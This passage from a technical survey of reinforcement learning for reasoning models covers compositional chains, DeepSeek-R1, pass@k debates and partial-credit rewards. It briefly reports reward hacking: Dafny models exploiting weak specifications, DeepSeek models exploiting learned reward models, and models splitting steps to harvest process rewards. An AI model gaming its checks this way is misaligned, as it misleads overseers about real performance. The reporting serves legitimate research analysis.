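| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Even mixture of lengths 1 to 5 | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Stages from 1 to 5 | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Each stage made the next one easier. After training on chains of up to three problems, the model solved 15.6% of four-problem chains, up from 6.7% at the start, so it had more successes to learn from in the fourth stage.

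Motwani and colleagues think that training only on chains of five failed because rewards were too rare, but this may not be the whole explanation. At a pass rate of 3.6%, up to 44% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success. The share would be lower if the model solved a few chains often and most never.

The staged model solved fewer than 4% of chains of six to eight problems, longer than any in training, in a single attempt. But it solved more of these chains than the original model when both had 128 attempts. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved similarly, from 11.8% to 35.3% on chains of two. The gain was smaller for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chains of harder problems, where average accuracy over lengths one to four rose from 45.5% to 50.7%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single problems had already raised that average to 47.8%.

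Training on the GSM8K chains also helped with harder mathematics. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school competition, rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after reinforcement learning on single GSM8K problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the model solved fewer than two more on average than before training. On MATH-500, a larger set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 69.2%. Accuracy rose much more on propositional logic, from 22.9% to 47.1%, and fell slightly on geometry.

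### Accuracy on single problems is not enough

The original model solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains and about 57% of three-problem chains. The actual figures were 35.1% and 20.1%. Motwani and colleagues therefore add a second factor for each position j in the chain:

sⱼ = p × σⱼ × sⱼ₋₁.

Here sⱼ is the chance that everything is right up to problem j, p is the accuracy on single problems, and σⱼ covers whatever else position j requires, such as keeping track of earlier results. The accuracies in the table imply that σ₂ rose from 0.51 before training to 0.79 after all five stages, while p rose only from 0.83 to 0.86.

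One failed solution shows what this factor might include. The original model correctly worked out that Peter had paid $20. The next problem should have started with 20 gallons of root beer, but the model started with 5 gallons and then subtracted three party guests from them.

The result doesn't contradict pⁿ, because that formula uses the accuracy of a step given the earlier ones, which is p × σⱼ in this notation. But accuracy on isolated problems poorly predicted accuracy within a chain, as in the running-sum task. This complicates the popular account of reasoning models, because a higher score on short questions need not produce longer chains. Part of the shortfall may instead arise because replacing the numbers in a familiar problem can make it harder.

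### Whether training needs stages

Earlier work suggests that strict stages aren't essential. In *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) started a model near the end of a correct worked solution and rewarded it for reaching the right answer. They then moved the starting point back, so the model mostly had to learn one new part of the solution at a time. Llama2-7B averaged 61.5% on eight reasoning tasks with ordinary reinforcement learning, 62.8% when the starting point moved back in stages, and 65.6% when training mixed all the starting points. In the staged version, accuracy dropped sharply at each change of stage. Unlike the GSM8K chains, this method requires worked solutions.

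Training on the even mixture of GSM8K chains, by contrast, left the model worse at chains than no training. The cause was probably unstable training rather than a general weakness of mixtures, since an even mixture had worked well for the same Qwen model on the equation problems of Ran-Milo and colleagues. The successful runs all included problems only slightly harder than those the model could already solve, whether or not the problems came in order of difficulty.

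Training doesn't need many long problems. In a four-stage version of their experiment, Motwani and colleagues halved the number of four-problem chains from 100 to 50 and used more short ones. Accuracy on chains of four was about the same (16.1% compared with 16.6%), but training took 24% more tokens.

### Learning to combine known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on problems that could not have appeared in its pretraining data. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated letters, turning "tihess" into "tihes". The model first solved problems with the function definitions in the prompt. The researchers then removed the definitions and fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions, so that it had to memorize what each function did.

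A second stage trained the model with reinforcement learning on single functions (Level 1) or on pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)) (Level 2). The test used functions that did not appear in this stage.

After reinforcement learning on single functions, the model applied one function correctly about 90% of the time. If errors were independent, it would have got about 81% of pairs (Level 2) right, but it got fewer than 25% right, and almost none at Level 3. After reinforcement learning on pairs, accuracy was 64% at Level 2, 27% at Level 3 and about 15% at Level 4.

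To find out why, the researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify the answers at Level 3. The model trained on single functions ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers and misread it in over a third. The model trained on pairs never ignored the nesting, and most of its failures were mistakes in applying a single function. Per-step accuracy therefore became the main limit only after the model learned to combine the steps.

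Repeated fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same pairs worked much less well than reinforcement learning, reaching 15% at Level 2 and at most 2.6% at Level 3. The comparison doesn't show why, because reinforcement learning also uses the wrong attempts and, in this experiment, sampled new attempts after every update.

More attempts widened the gap on hard problems. At Level 5, a model trained on both single functions and pairs was 4 points ahead of the fine-tuned starting model when each had one attempt and about 25 points ahead when each had 1,024. On the first two levels, which the starting model could usually solve given enough attempts, the gap shrank.

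The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A model fine-tuned on the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Adding reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and including pairs of functions raised it to 35%, although none of the reinforcement learning involved Countdown. A model that had learned to combine string functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely.

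*OMEGA* (2025) reported that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills rarely taught models to combine them. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this was because its training did not encourage combining them. Later experiments support this explanation. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems instead of the original single problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) adds that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for models to combine them.

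The number of steps is only a rough measure of how hard a combination is. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked the structure of Countdown solutions during training. The expressions (a + b) × (c + d) and a − (b × (c + d)) both take three operations, but the first is balanced and the second nests to the right. Models learned shallow, balanced expressions first and continued to have trouble with right-nested ones, even compared with others of the same depth.

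### How much prior exposure a skill needs

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also controlled the pretraining. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, each with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which excludes lucky guesses.

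They then applied GRPO to problems from different ranges of difficulty. Problems with 11 to 14 operations worked best, which were longer than any in pretraining but which the model sometimes solved within 128 attempts. Training on them raised pass@128 on problems beyond the pretraining range by up to 42 percentage points. The gains disappeared when the training problems were already familiar or far too hard. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved single attempts but not pass@128, which was already close to its maximum.

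This fits GRPO's need for groups with both successes and failures. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that the model usually fails on one attempt but solves within many, and repeating the selection as the model improves. This would produce a curriculum without anyone ranking the problems by length.

A second experiment measured how often a skill has to appear in pretraining for reinforcement learning to build on it. In pretraining, the models saw problems with up to 20 operations in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but only two-operation problems in another, such as teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning then used problems of every length, split equally between the two settings. If the second setting made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, the models failed to learn it. If it made up 1%, they learned to solve even its 20-operation problems.

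The 1% figure probably doesn't hold in general. If it refers to tokens, it means about 100 million, far more than most obscure skills would get in a corpus of this size. Training in the first setting also included long chains, so the models mainly had to apply a kind of reasoning they had already learned to a new vocabulary.

Further next-token training can produce some of the gains that reinforcement learning produced. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of computation between reinforcement learning and "mid-training", meaning next-token training on worked solutions of 11 to 14 operations. Spending 20% on reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt accuracy on problems of that length, while spending 80% worked better on problems of 15 to 20 operations. On these longer problems, using both methods beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points.

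Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers added another 4 to 5 points on the longer problems. But a program could check every step exactly, so this is weak evidence about process rewards from a learned model.

### Tasks that the base model never solves

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a task on which its model had no successes. The task comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by their coloured tape. The researchers invented a small programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept every tape that contains a given sequence of colours and reject the rest.

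Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only fully correct programs made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. Performance improved for about 100 updates and then levelled off, with fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs passing every test.

Sun and colleagues then went back to rewarding only fully correct programs. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 updates and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. They call this "grokking", a term that usually refers to a network memorizing its training examples and only much later learning the general rule.

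The model's initial success rate may not have been exactly zero. Even with a true success rate of 0.02%, it would fail 12,800 times in a row about 8% of the time. The model may also have succeeded occasionally during the long plateau. Each update used 768 attempts, so a success rate of 0.1% would give at least one success in about half of the updates.

The jump could mean that the model suddenly found a new strategy. Gradual improvement in the parts of a program could also produce the same curve, because the program must pass every test, as in the relay from short to long problems that Huang and colleagues analysed. The success rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

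Partial credit was not enough on a harder family of puzzles, where the share of tests passed rose a little but no program ever passed them all. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only some kinds worked. Matching colour patterns led to near-complete mastery of the original task, while puzzles that treat the colours as binary digits did not, even though they were about as difficult. Easier programming puzzles may not contain the step that the model is missing, whereas a short chain of word problems contains the same kinds of step as a long one.

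In a second task, the model had to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training separately on features such as moving boxes and gravity, it could combine some of them, with success rates of 60% to 70%, compared with almost zero before training. Sun and colleagues suggest that this went better than in *OMEGA* because pieces of code can be merged without a new strategy. The model still failed almost every time on problems that required a new strategy, such as finding the special cases in which a ball repeats its path exactly.

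### Whether reinforcement learning creates new procedures

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested whether a model would invent a method that its earlier training had left out. Their task was arithmetic modulo 11 with relabelled numbers. Half of the problems gave a starting value and asked for the result of several operations, so they were easiest to solve by working forward. The other half gave the result and asked for the starting value, so working backward was easiest.

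The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems of two to five steps, using forward solutions, backward solutions or a random mixture. All three versions got about 80% right. They then applied reinforcement learning to problems of six to nine steps. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%, while the model trained on both methods reached at least 95% because it had learned which method to use for which problem. None of the models developed a method that was missing from its fine-tuning data, but they trained for only 500 to 1,000 updates.

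Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, reached a similar conclusion with programs that transform coloured grids. The model sees examples of grids before and after a transformation and has to write a program, choosing from 119 basic operations. Before fine-tuning, the models solved none of the tasks within 64 attempts. A model fine-tuned only on single operations also learned no combinations from GRPO.

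Fine-tuning on two-operation examples taught the model to combine operations, but only if no single operation gave the same result. For instance, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees. After training on such reducible examples, a model with 8 billion parameters solved 0.6% of two-operation tasks within 64 attempts, compared with 18.3% after training on irreducible ones. Reinforcement learning then added only 2.1 percentage points, and nothing when the model had 256 or more attempts. Reinforcement learning also did not help with programs of three or four operations.

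All of these results are consistent with the view that a model needs the individual skills first. Whether reinforcement learning then extends them seems to depend on the task:

| Study | Who finds the sequence of steps | Success on the training problems before reinforcement learning | Harder problems afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motwani and colleagues | The prompt gives it | Some at every length | Improved |
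| Yuan and colleagues | The prompt gives it | Some, given many attempts | Improved |
| Zhang and colleagues | The model | Some within 128 attempts | Improved |
| Ma and Anand | The model | Some, after two-operation examples | No clear change |

In the string task, the expression specifies which functions to apply and in what order, so the model mostly has to execute them. In the grid task, the model has to search for the operations, and a third operation multiplies the number of possible programs by up to 119. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it, because the models of Zhang and colleagues also had to work out the order of the steps. However, their harder problems were only slightly longer than the training problems, and each story named the quantities involved.

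The forward-only model solved more than half of its problems, so it was rewarded often, but only for the method it already used. A lack of reward therefore can't explain why it never learned to work backward. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, partial credit helped because it moved their model towards programs it would otherwise hardly ever have written.

Some of the dispute is about what counts as new. Yuan and colleagues call the ability to combine known functions a new skill, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues would call longer chains of known steps an improvement of an existing method. The Manufactoria result is the best evidence that training can produce a procedure that is new in a stronger sense, because the model went from no observed successes to solving nearly every puzzle. But the model already knew how to program, and it may have needed only to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar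 language.

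## Reinforcement learning on pretrained models

Developers have also applied outcome rewards to general models, although nobody knows exactly which skills these models learned in pretraining. OpenAI gave the first public demonstration when it released o1 in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar training run in much more detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) then published a version in *Nature*, with a long supplement, as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

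### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

In its simplest experiment, DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base without supervised fine-tuning first. The base model had 671 billion parameters and had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The prompt required the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags, but did not specify how it should reason.

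A program calculated the reward by fixed rules. In mathematics, it compared the final answer with an answer key and gave 1 or 0. In programming, it ran the code on a set of tests. Attempts that used the tags correctly earned a second, equally weighted reward. Nothing scored the reasoning itself. The researchers avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen models exploit them in large training runs.

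Some attempts probably earned rewards by luck. DeepSeek's science questions had four to eight answer choices, so a blind guess would be right between an eighth and a quarter of the time. The company left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

Each update used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million attempts. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. On MATH, which sorts competition problems into five levels, accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%. Accuracy on the three easiest levels reached at least 90% early in training.

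If every training problem had a pass rate of 15.6%, about 93% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success, so R1-Zero probably had plenty to learn from at the start. The run is good evidence that outcome rewards work on a base model that is already right fairly often, but it provides little evidence of how often the model has to be right.

The scores also don't show how the model improved. If every AIME problem took the same number of steps and any wrong step made the final answer wrong, the error rate per step would have had to fall about sevenfold, whatever the number of steps. But a model that made as many errors as before and corrected about 87% of them would have improved by a similar amount.

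### Longer answers and self-checking

R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training, although the reward included no term for length. At update 8,200, DeepSeek's researchers doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy then jumped. They are therefore not quite right to attribute the growth solely to the model's own adaptation.

The model also began to revisit its earlier steps. While solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x, an intermediate version worked through some algebra, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation.

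To measure this behaviour, the researchers counted how often ten words that suggest reflection appeared, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "but". By the end of training, the count was five to seven times higher than at the start. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after update 8,000.

These counts are weak evidence of self-correction. Longer answers contain more of every word, and "but" often appears where the model isn't checking its work. The sharp rise in "wait" also came at about the time the length limit doubled. More importantly, the horizon depends on the share of its errors that a model finds and fixes, which word counts can't measure.

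Guo and colleagues also compared long answers with repeated short ones. On a collection of mathematics contests from 2024, the later model DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% of problems with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without such training, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Taking a majority vote over 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens in total than DeepSeek-R1 but hardly improved GPT-4o's score. This fits the idea that later reasoning is useful because it can build on earlier reasoning, while independent samples can't build on each other. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate this effect.

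R1-Zero may not have invented self-checking. Its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and some web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. To exclude imitation of o1, the researchers trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a model that came out a month before o1. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard chat version of the same model. Long reasoning by o1 therefore wasn't necessary for the gain, though ordinary mathematical text could still have taught the model to check its work. (Earlier runs on two other small models had brought no meaningful improvement.)

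R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1 by alternating supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. R1 scored only slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME, at 79.8%, but on hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it scored 34%, twice R1-Zero's score. The most successful version was therefore not trained with outcome rewards alone.

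### Process rewards and tree search at DeepSeek

Before they settled on outcome rewards, DeepSeek's researchers tried a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution. They struggled to define a step in general reasoning, and struggled even more to decide whether a step was right. Labels from other models were not good enough, and human labels were too expensive to collect at scale. The model being trained also learned to exploit the scores, and retraining the reward model to prevent this would have taken more computation.

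They also tried Monte Carlo tree search, a method that the Go program AlphaGo had made famous. The language model divided its answers into tagged steps. A second network, the value model, estimated how promising each partial answer was to guide which ones to extend. They then trained both networks on the solutions the search found.

A language model can continue a text in far more ways than a player can move in a board game. The researchers limited how far the search could extend each partial answer, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train, and without a good one the cycle of search and training did not keep improving the model.

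Both methods could still help a finished model choose or find better answers. Guo and colleagues give no scores for the failed attempts and warn that the failures don't prove the methods can't work. At most, the attempts show that outcome rewards were easier to use at this scale.

### Does training add anything to the base model?

After reinforcement learning, a model may score higher on single attempts because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it more often produces solutions it could already produce occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these explanations by comparing pass@k before and after training.

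*DeepSeekMath* reported in 2024 that reinforcement learning could raise single-attempt accuracy without raising pass@k. In April 2025, Yue and colleagues reported a stronger pattern across a larger set of open models. The trained models were ahead at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew. Yue and colleagues proposed that the base model already contains all the correct lines of reasoning, and that training makes it find them more efficiently but reduces the range of problems it can solve.

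An example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt. After training, it has a 90% chance on 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. Training has raised single-attempt accuracy from 5% to 72%. But with 32 attempts at each problem, the base model solves about 81% of the problems at least once, and the trained model only 80%.

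Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that pass@k gives credit for right answers reached by wrong reasoning. This flaw is serious at large k. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would find the right answer to about 64% of the problems.

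The metric CoT-pass@k counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. The paper that introduced it used an open reasoning model with 8 billion parameters to judge each chain several times.

| Measure | What counts as success on a problem | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate (pass@1) | The right answer in a single attempt | Doesn't separate new solutions from more frequent old ones |
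| Pass@k | At least one right answer in k attempts | Counts lucky guesses, especially at large k |
| CoT-pass@k | At least one right answer in k attempts with reasoning that the judge accepts | Depends on the judge |

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with outcome rewards on 17,000 mathematics problems. On pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model and overtook it with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training data cutoff, so the model could not have memorized those problems.

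Other benchmarks showed much smaller gains. On MATH-500 and AMC23, another set of competition problems, the base model could also find correct solutions given enough attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics questions, the trained model was no better than the base model, perhaps because it was trained only on problems with whole-number answers.

The judge is the weakest part of this argument. The researchers manually checked cases where the answer was right but the judge rejected all the reasoning, and they agreed with the judge. This check could catch sound solutions that the judge wrongly rejected, but not unsound ones that it accepted. Each problem gets 1,024 attempts, and one wrongly accepted solution is enough for the problem to count as solved. The judge might also be more lenient towards reasoning in the style of trained models.

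Programming problems give clearer evidence, since a program that passes many hidden tests is rarely a lucky guess. Wen and colleagues found that, on most versions of LiveCodeBench, AceReason-Nemotron-7B had a higher pass@k than the model it was trained from, even at large k. But the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning would add to an ordinary base model.

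They also argue that rewarding correct answers can improve the reasoning, as long as sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does. Barzilai and colleagues placed essentially the same condition on individual steps.

### Which readings of pass@k survive

The base models don't always catch up with their RL-trained versions, even on ordinary pass@k. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen models with GRPO and tested them on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025.

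| Model | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 128 attempts, before | 128 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 6.5% | 15.4% | 47.0% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 4.4% | 19.1% | 48.6% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 18.6% | 28.1% | 64.1% | 68.1% |

At 128 attempts, the trained models still solved two or three more problems than the originals, but the originals might overtake them with more attempts. Most of the gain was in efficiency. The trained version of Qwen3-4B-Base solved about as many problems in one attempt as the original did in four.

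ProRL, a 2025 study of much longer training, reported new kinds of solutions but also lower pass@k in some tests. It suggested that earlier experiments may have covered too few subjects and stopped before the models had explored enough. The Manufactoria result is consistent with this.

The claim that base models already contain every correct solution is therefore too strong. The weaker claim that training mostly makes existing solutions more frequent and can lose some rare ones fits the evidence on mathematics well. It also fits the simulations by Plyusov and colleagues in which rewards became concentrated on fewer correct answers.

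Making correct steps more frequent greatly improves a model's chance of completing a long chain, even if the model could already produce each step. Suppose that training raises the probability of a correct step from 20% to 80%. With 20 attempts at a single step, the original model succeeds at least once 99% of the time and the trained model almost always, so pass@20 hardly changes. But the chance of completing ten such steps in a row rises from one in 10 million to 11%. Sampling the original model many times at each step can make up the difference only if something can recognize the correct step.

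### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen models improved on mathematics benchmarks even when trained with random rewards. Random rewards don't depend on the answer, so they can't teach the model which answers are right. The gain must come from side effects of training that strengthen behaviors the model already had.

A model's benchmark score can rise because it learns the expected answer format. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 1,000 counterexamples to false mathematical claims. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 13% to about 55%, although the training data contained nothing from that benchmark. The original model had scored so low largely because it didn't write its answers in the expected format. On GSM8K, where format was not a problem, fine-tuning barely changed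 the score (83% before and 82% after). Reinforcement learning then raised the GSM8K score to 88%, a smaller but more convincing gain.

A higher mathematics score for a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that the reward taught it to reason, unless the researchers also tested an uninformative reward. This affects much of the field because many experiments use Qwen models. Comparisons between training sets are more reliable. Motwani and colleagues trained the same Qwen model separately on single problems and on chains of problems, with the same kind of reward, and only training on chains taught it to solve longer chains. Random rewards are also unlikely to explain gains on problems the model almost never solved before training.

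### How rare success can be

In the programming language Dafny, a specification describes what a program must do, and an automatic verifier checks whether the program always does it. Models see little Dafny code in pretraining. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) trained open models with GRPO and variants of it, using the verifier to score their programs. The mean reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

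If every attempt had a 2.2% chance of success, about 30% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success, so the model would still have something to learn from.

The models had found weaknesses in the specifications, so Tan doubts that they had become better at writing verified programs. For example, a specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in order, and a program that always returns an empty list would then pass. When real solutions are rare and such loopholes are easy to find, most of the early rewards go to programs that exploit the loopholes, and training makes those programs more common.

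Tan then removed the tasks with weak specifications and let the models see the verifier's feedback and try again. The share of programs that passed rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. This is better evidence of learning, but the starting rate was no longer as low as 2.2%.

Even an accurate average success rate of 2.2% would not determine how much a model can learn. If all the successes came from a few problems that the model always solves, it would learn nothing from GRPO.

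On longer tasks, complete success can be too rare for a model to learn from. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 122 billion parameters to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal, such as finding and repairing a fault in a program. A task could take more than 300 rounds of commands, and automated checks then tested the result.

The researchers' first reinforcement learning run rewarded the model only for completing the whole task. It raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks, from 43.8% to 47.2%, a gain of about three tasks. Supervised fine-tuning alone had reached 49.4%. On a new set of harder training tasks, complete successes were too rare to give a useful signal, so the researchers set the reward to the number of checks an attempt passed, divided by 20. This run started from the fine-tuned model and reached 64.0%.

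Partial credit can help when complete success is rare. If an attempt at a task has an independent 70% chance of passing each of ten checks, it has only a 2.8% chance of passing all ten. A reward for complete success alone then gives the same score to the other 97% of attempts, although some pass nine checks and others pass four. This mattered particularly in the T1 runs, because the model made only one attempt at each task per update, so there was no group of attempts to compare it with.

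Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't credit the reward alone for the improvement from 49.4% to 64.0%. The two runs also differed in their training tasks, their starting models and how the researchers prepared the critic, a second network that predicts the reward. Partial credit didn't make every task learnable either. Reinforcement learning raised success on medium tasks from 58% to 78%, but on hard tasks only from 30% to 33%.

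A benchmark score is also a poor predictor of whether training can start. The terminal model already solved more than 40% of its benchmark, but it rarely completed the new training tasks.

Neither study gives a minimum pass rate for reinforcement learning in general. The minimum depends on the number of attempts per problem, the length of training and how the successes are spread over the problems. It also depends on whether an early success teaches the model something it can use on other problems, as the theory of coverage and of mixed difficulties would suggest.

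### Rewards for correct steps

Process reward models became well known through work by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI in 2023. Liu and colleagues use such a model more narrowly than DeepSeek did, only to find the first mistake in a solution with a wrong answer. The steps before the mistake then earn half the reward for a right answer, and the steps after it earn nothing.

This addresses a waste of information, since 88% of a sample of 3,000 failed solutions had at least one correct step before the first mistake, and on average that mistake came about a third of the way through. The researchers also took AIME 2025 questions that the model had failed in all 32 attempts and let it continue from the correct beginnings of those attempts. It solved eight of the questions. This suggests that the model had been on a workable path, but the comparison favors the continuations. With 32 continuations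 from each beginning, a question could get more than 1,000 extra attempts, so some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

In theory, rewarding correct beginnings can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Liu and colleagues analyse a tree of possible steps in which few paths lead to the answer. If only the answer is rewarded, the number of attempts grows at least as fast as about 2ᴴ/H, where H is the number of steps. If correct beginnings are also rewarded, it grows in proportion to H, apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, 20 steps would need at least 52,000 attempts in the first case and about 20 in the second.

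In practice, the gain was much smaller. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 20.2% | 16.8% | 37.1% |
| Final answer only | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Final answer mixed with average step score | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Final answer, plus credit for the share of correct steps | 32.4% | 35.0% | 43.1% |
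| Final answer, plus reward for the correct beginning | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

Rewarding correct beginnings improved results by 1.4 to 1.9 points over outcome rewards. The two older ways of using step scores mostly did worse than using no step scores, which fits DeepSeek's experience. One likely reason is that both turn the scores into a single number for the whole solution, so the correct steps and the mistake still get the same credit.

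Models learned to exploit the new method too, by splitting their work into many small steps so that more text fell in the rewarded part before the first mistake. The researchers largely stopped this by withholding the reward from the last stretch before the mistake. They did not need the compute-intensive continuations that Singh and colleagues had sampled to score each step, and the process reward model added only about 10% to the running time.

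Zouak and colleagues compared rewarding the result with giving partial credit on a task where success was already common. They took true theorems and removed one condition from each, which often makes the claim false. For example, "every group of prime order is commutative" becomes false without "of prime order". The model had to give an object that meets the remaining conditions but violates the conclusion. A program checked each condition separately.

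The dense reward gave most of its credit for contradicting the conclusion, some for each remaining condition that the object met, and a little for correct format. The sparse reward gave credit only for contradicting the conclusion, so an object could earn it without meeting the remaining conditions and being a valid counterexample. Fine-tuning had already brought the success rate to about 35%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 50.2% with the dense reward and 49.7% with the sparse one, a difference of one problem out of 201. Over four runs with different random seeds, the success rate averaged 49% with the dense reward and 46% with the sparse one.

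Partial credit could add little here because, at a success rate of 35%, about 80% of groups of four attempts would contain both successes and failures if all problems were equally hard. The result is compatible with the terminal experiments, where complete successes were rare. It comes mainly from one small model, although a limited check on a second model gave similar results.

The rewards did lead to different behavior on true theorems, which have no counterexample. When the researchers presented such theorems in the same format as the training problems, the model trained with the sparse reward recognized 66% of them as true, and the one trained with the dense reward only 33%. Under the dense reward, a wrong counterexample in the right format always earned something, while giving up carried a penalty of 0.3. Under the sparse reward, both earned nothing, so training didn't favor inventing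 a counterexample when the model couldn't find one.

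## Model size, pretraining and training compute

Outcome rewards can only strengthen solutions that a model sometimes finds, so base models had to be able to find some solutions before this training could work. For several years, larger model size was the obvious explanation for how they gained that ability.

### Why written reasoning first helped only large models

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) put a few worked solutions in the prompt so that the model would write out its own reasoning. This improved accuracy only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly. The gains were larger on more complicated problems.

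Gradual improvement in per-step accuracy could produce this pattern. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and a model answering directly is right 10% of the time. At 60% accuracy per step, a written chain gets all five steps right only 8% of the time, slightly worse than answering directly. At 80%, it succeeds 33% of the time. If direct answers improve more slowly than individual steps, written chains can go from harmful to very useful without the model gaining any new ability.

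Researchers came to call such abilities "emergent". In the usual definition, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats, a model's performance stays at chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarizes their argument, an all-or-nothing score can make smooth improvement look like a sudden jump.

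In an example with invented numbers, the correct answer is ten tokens long, and the loss per token (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right token) halves with every tenfold increase in model size. If all tokens are equally hard, a loss of L means an accuracy of e⁻ᴸ per token.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
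|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

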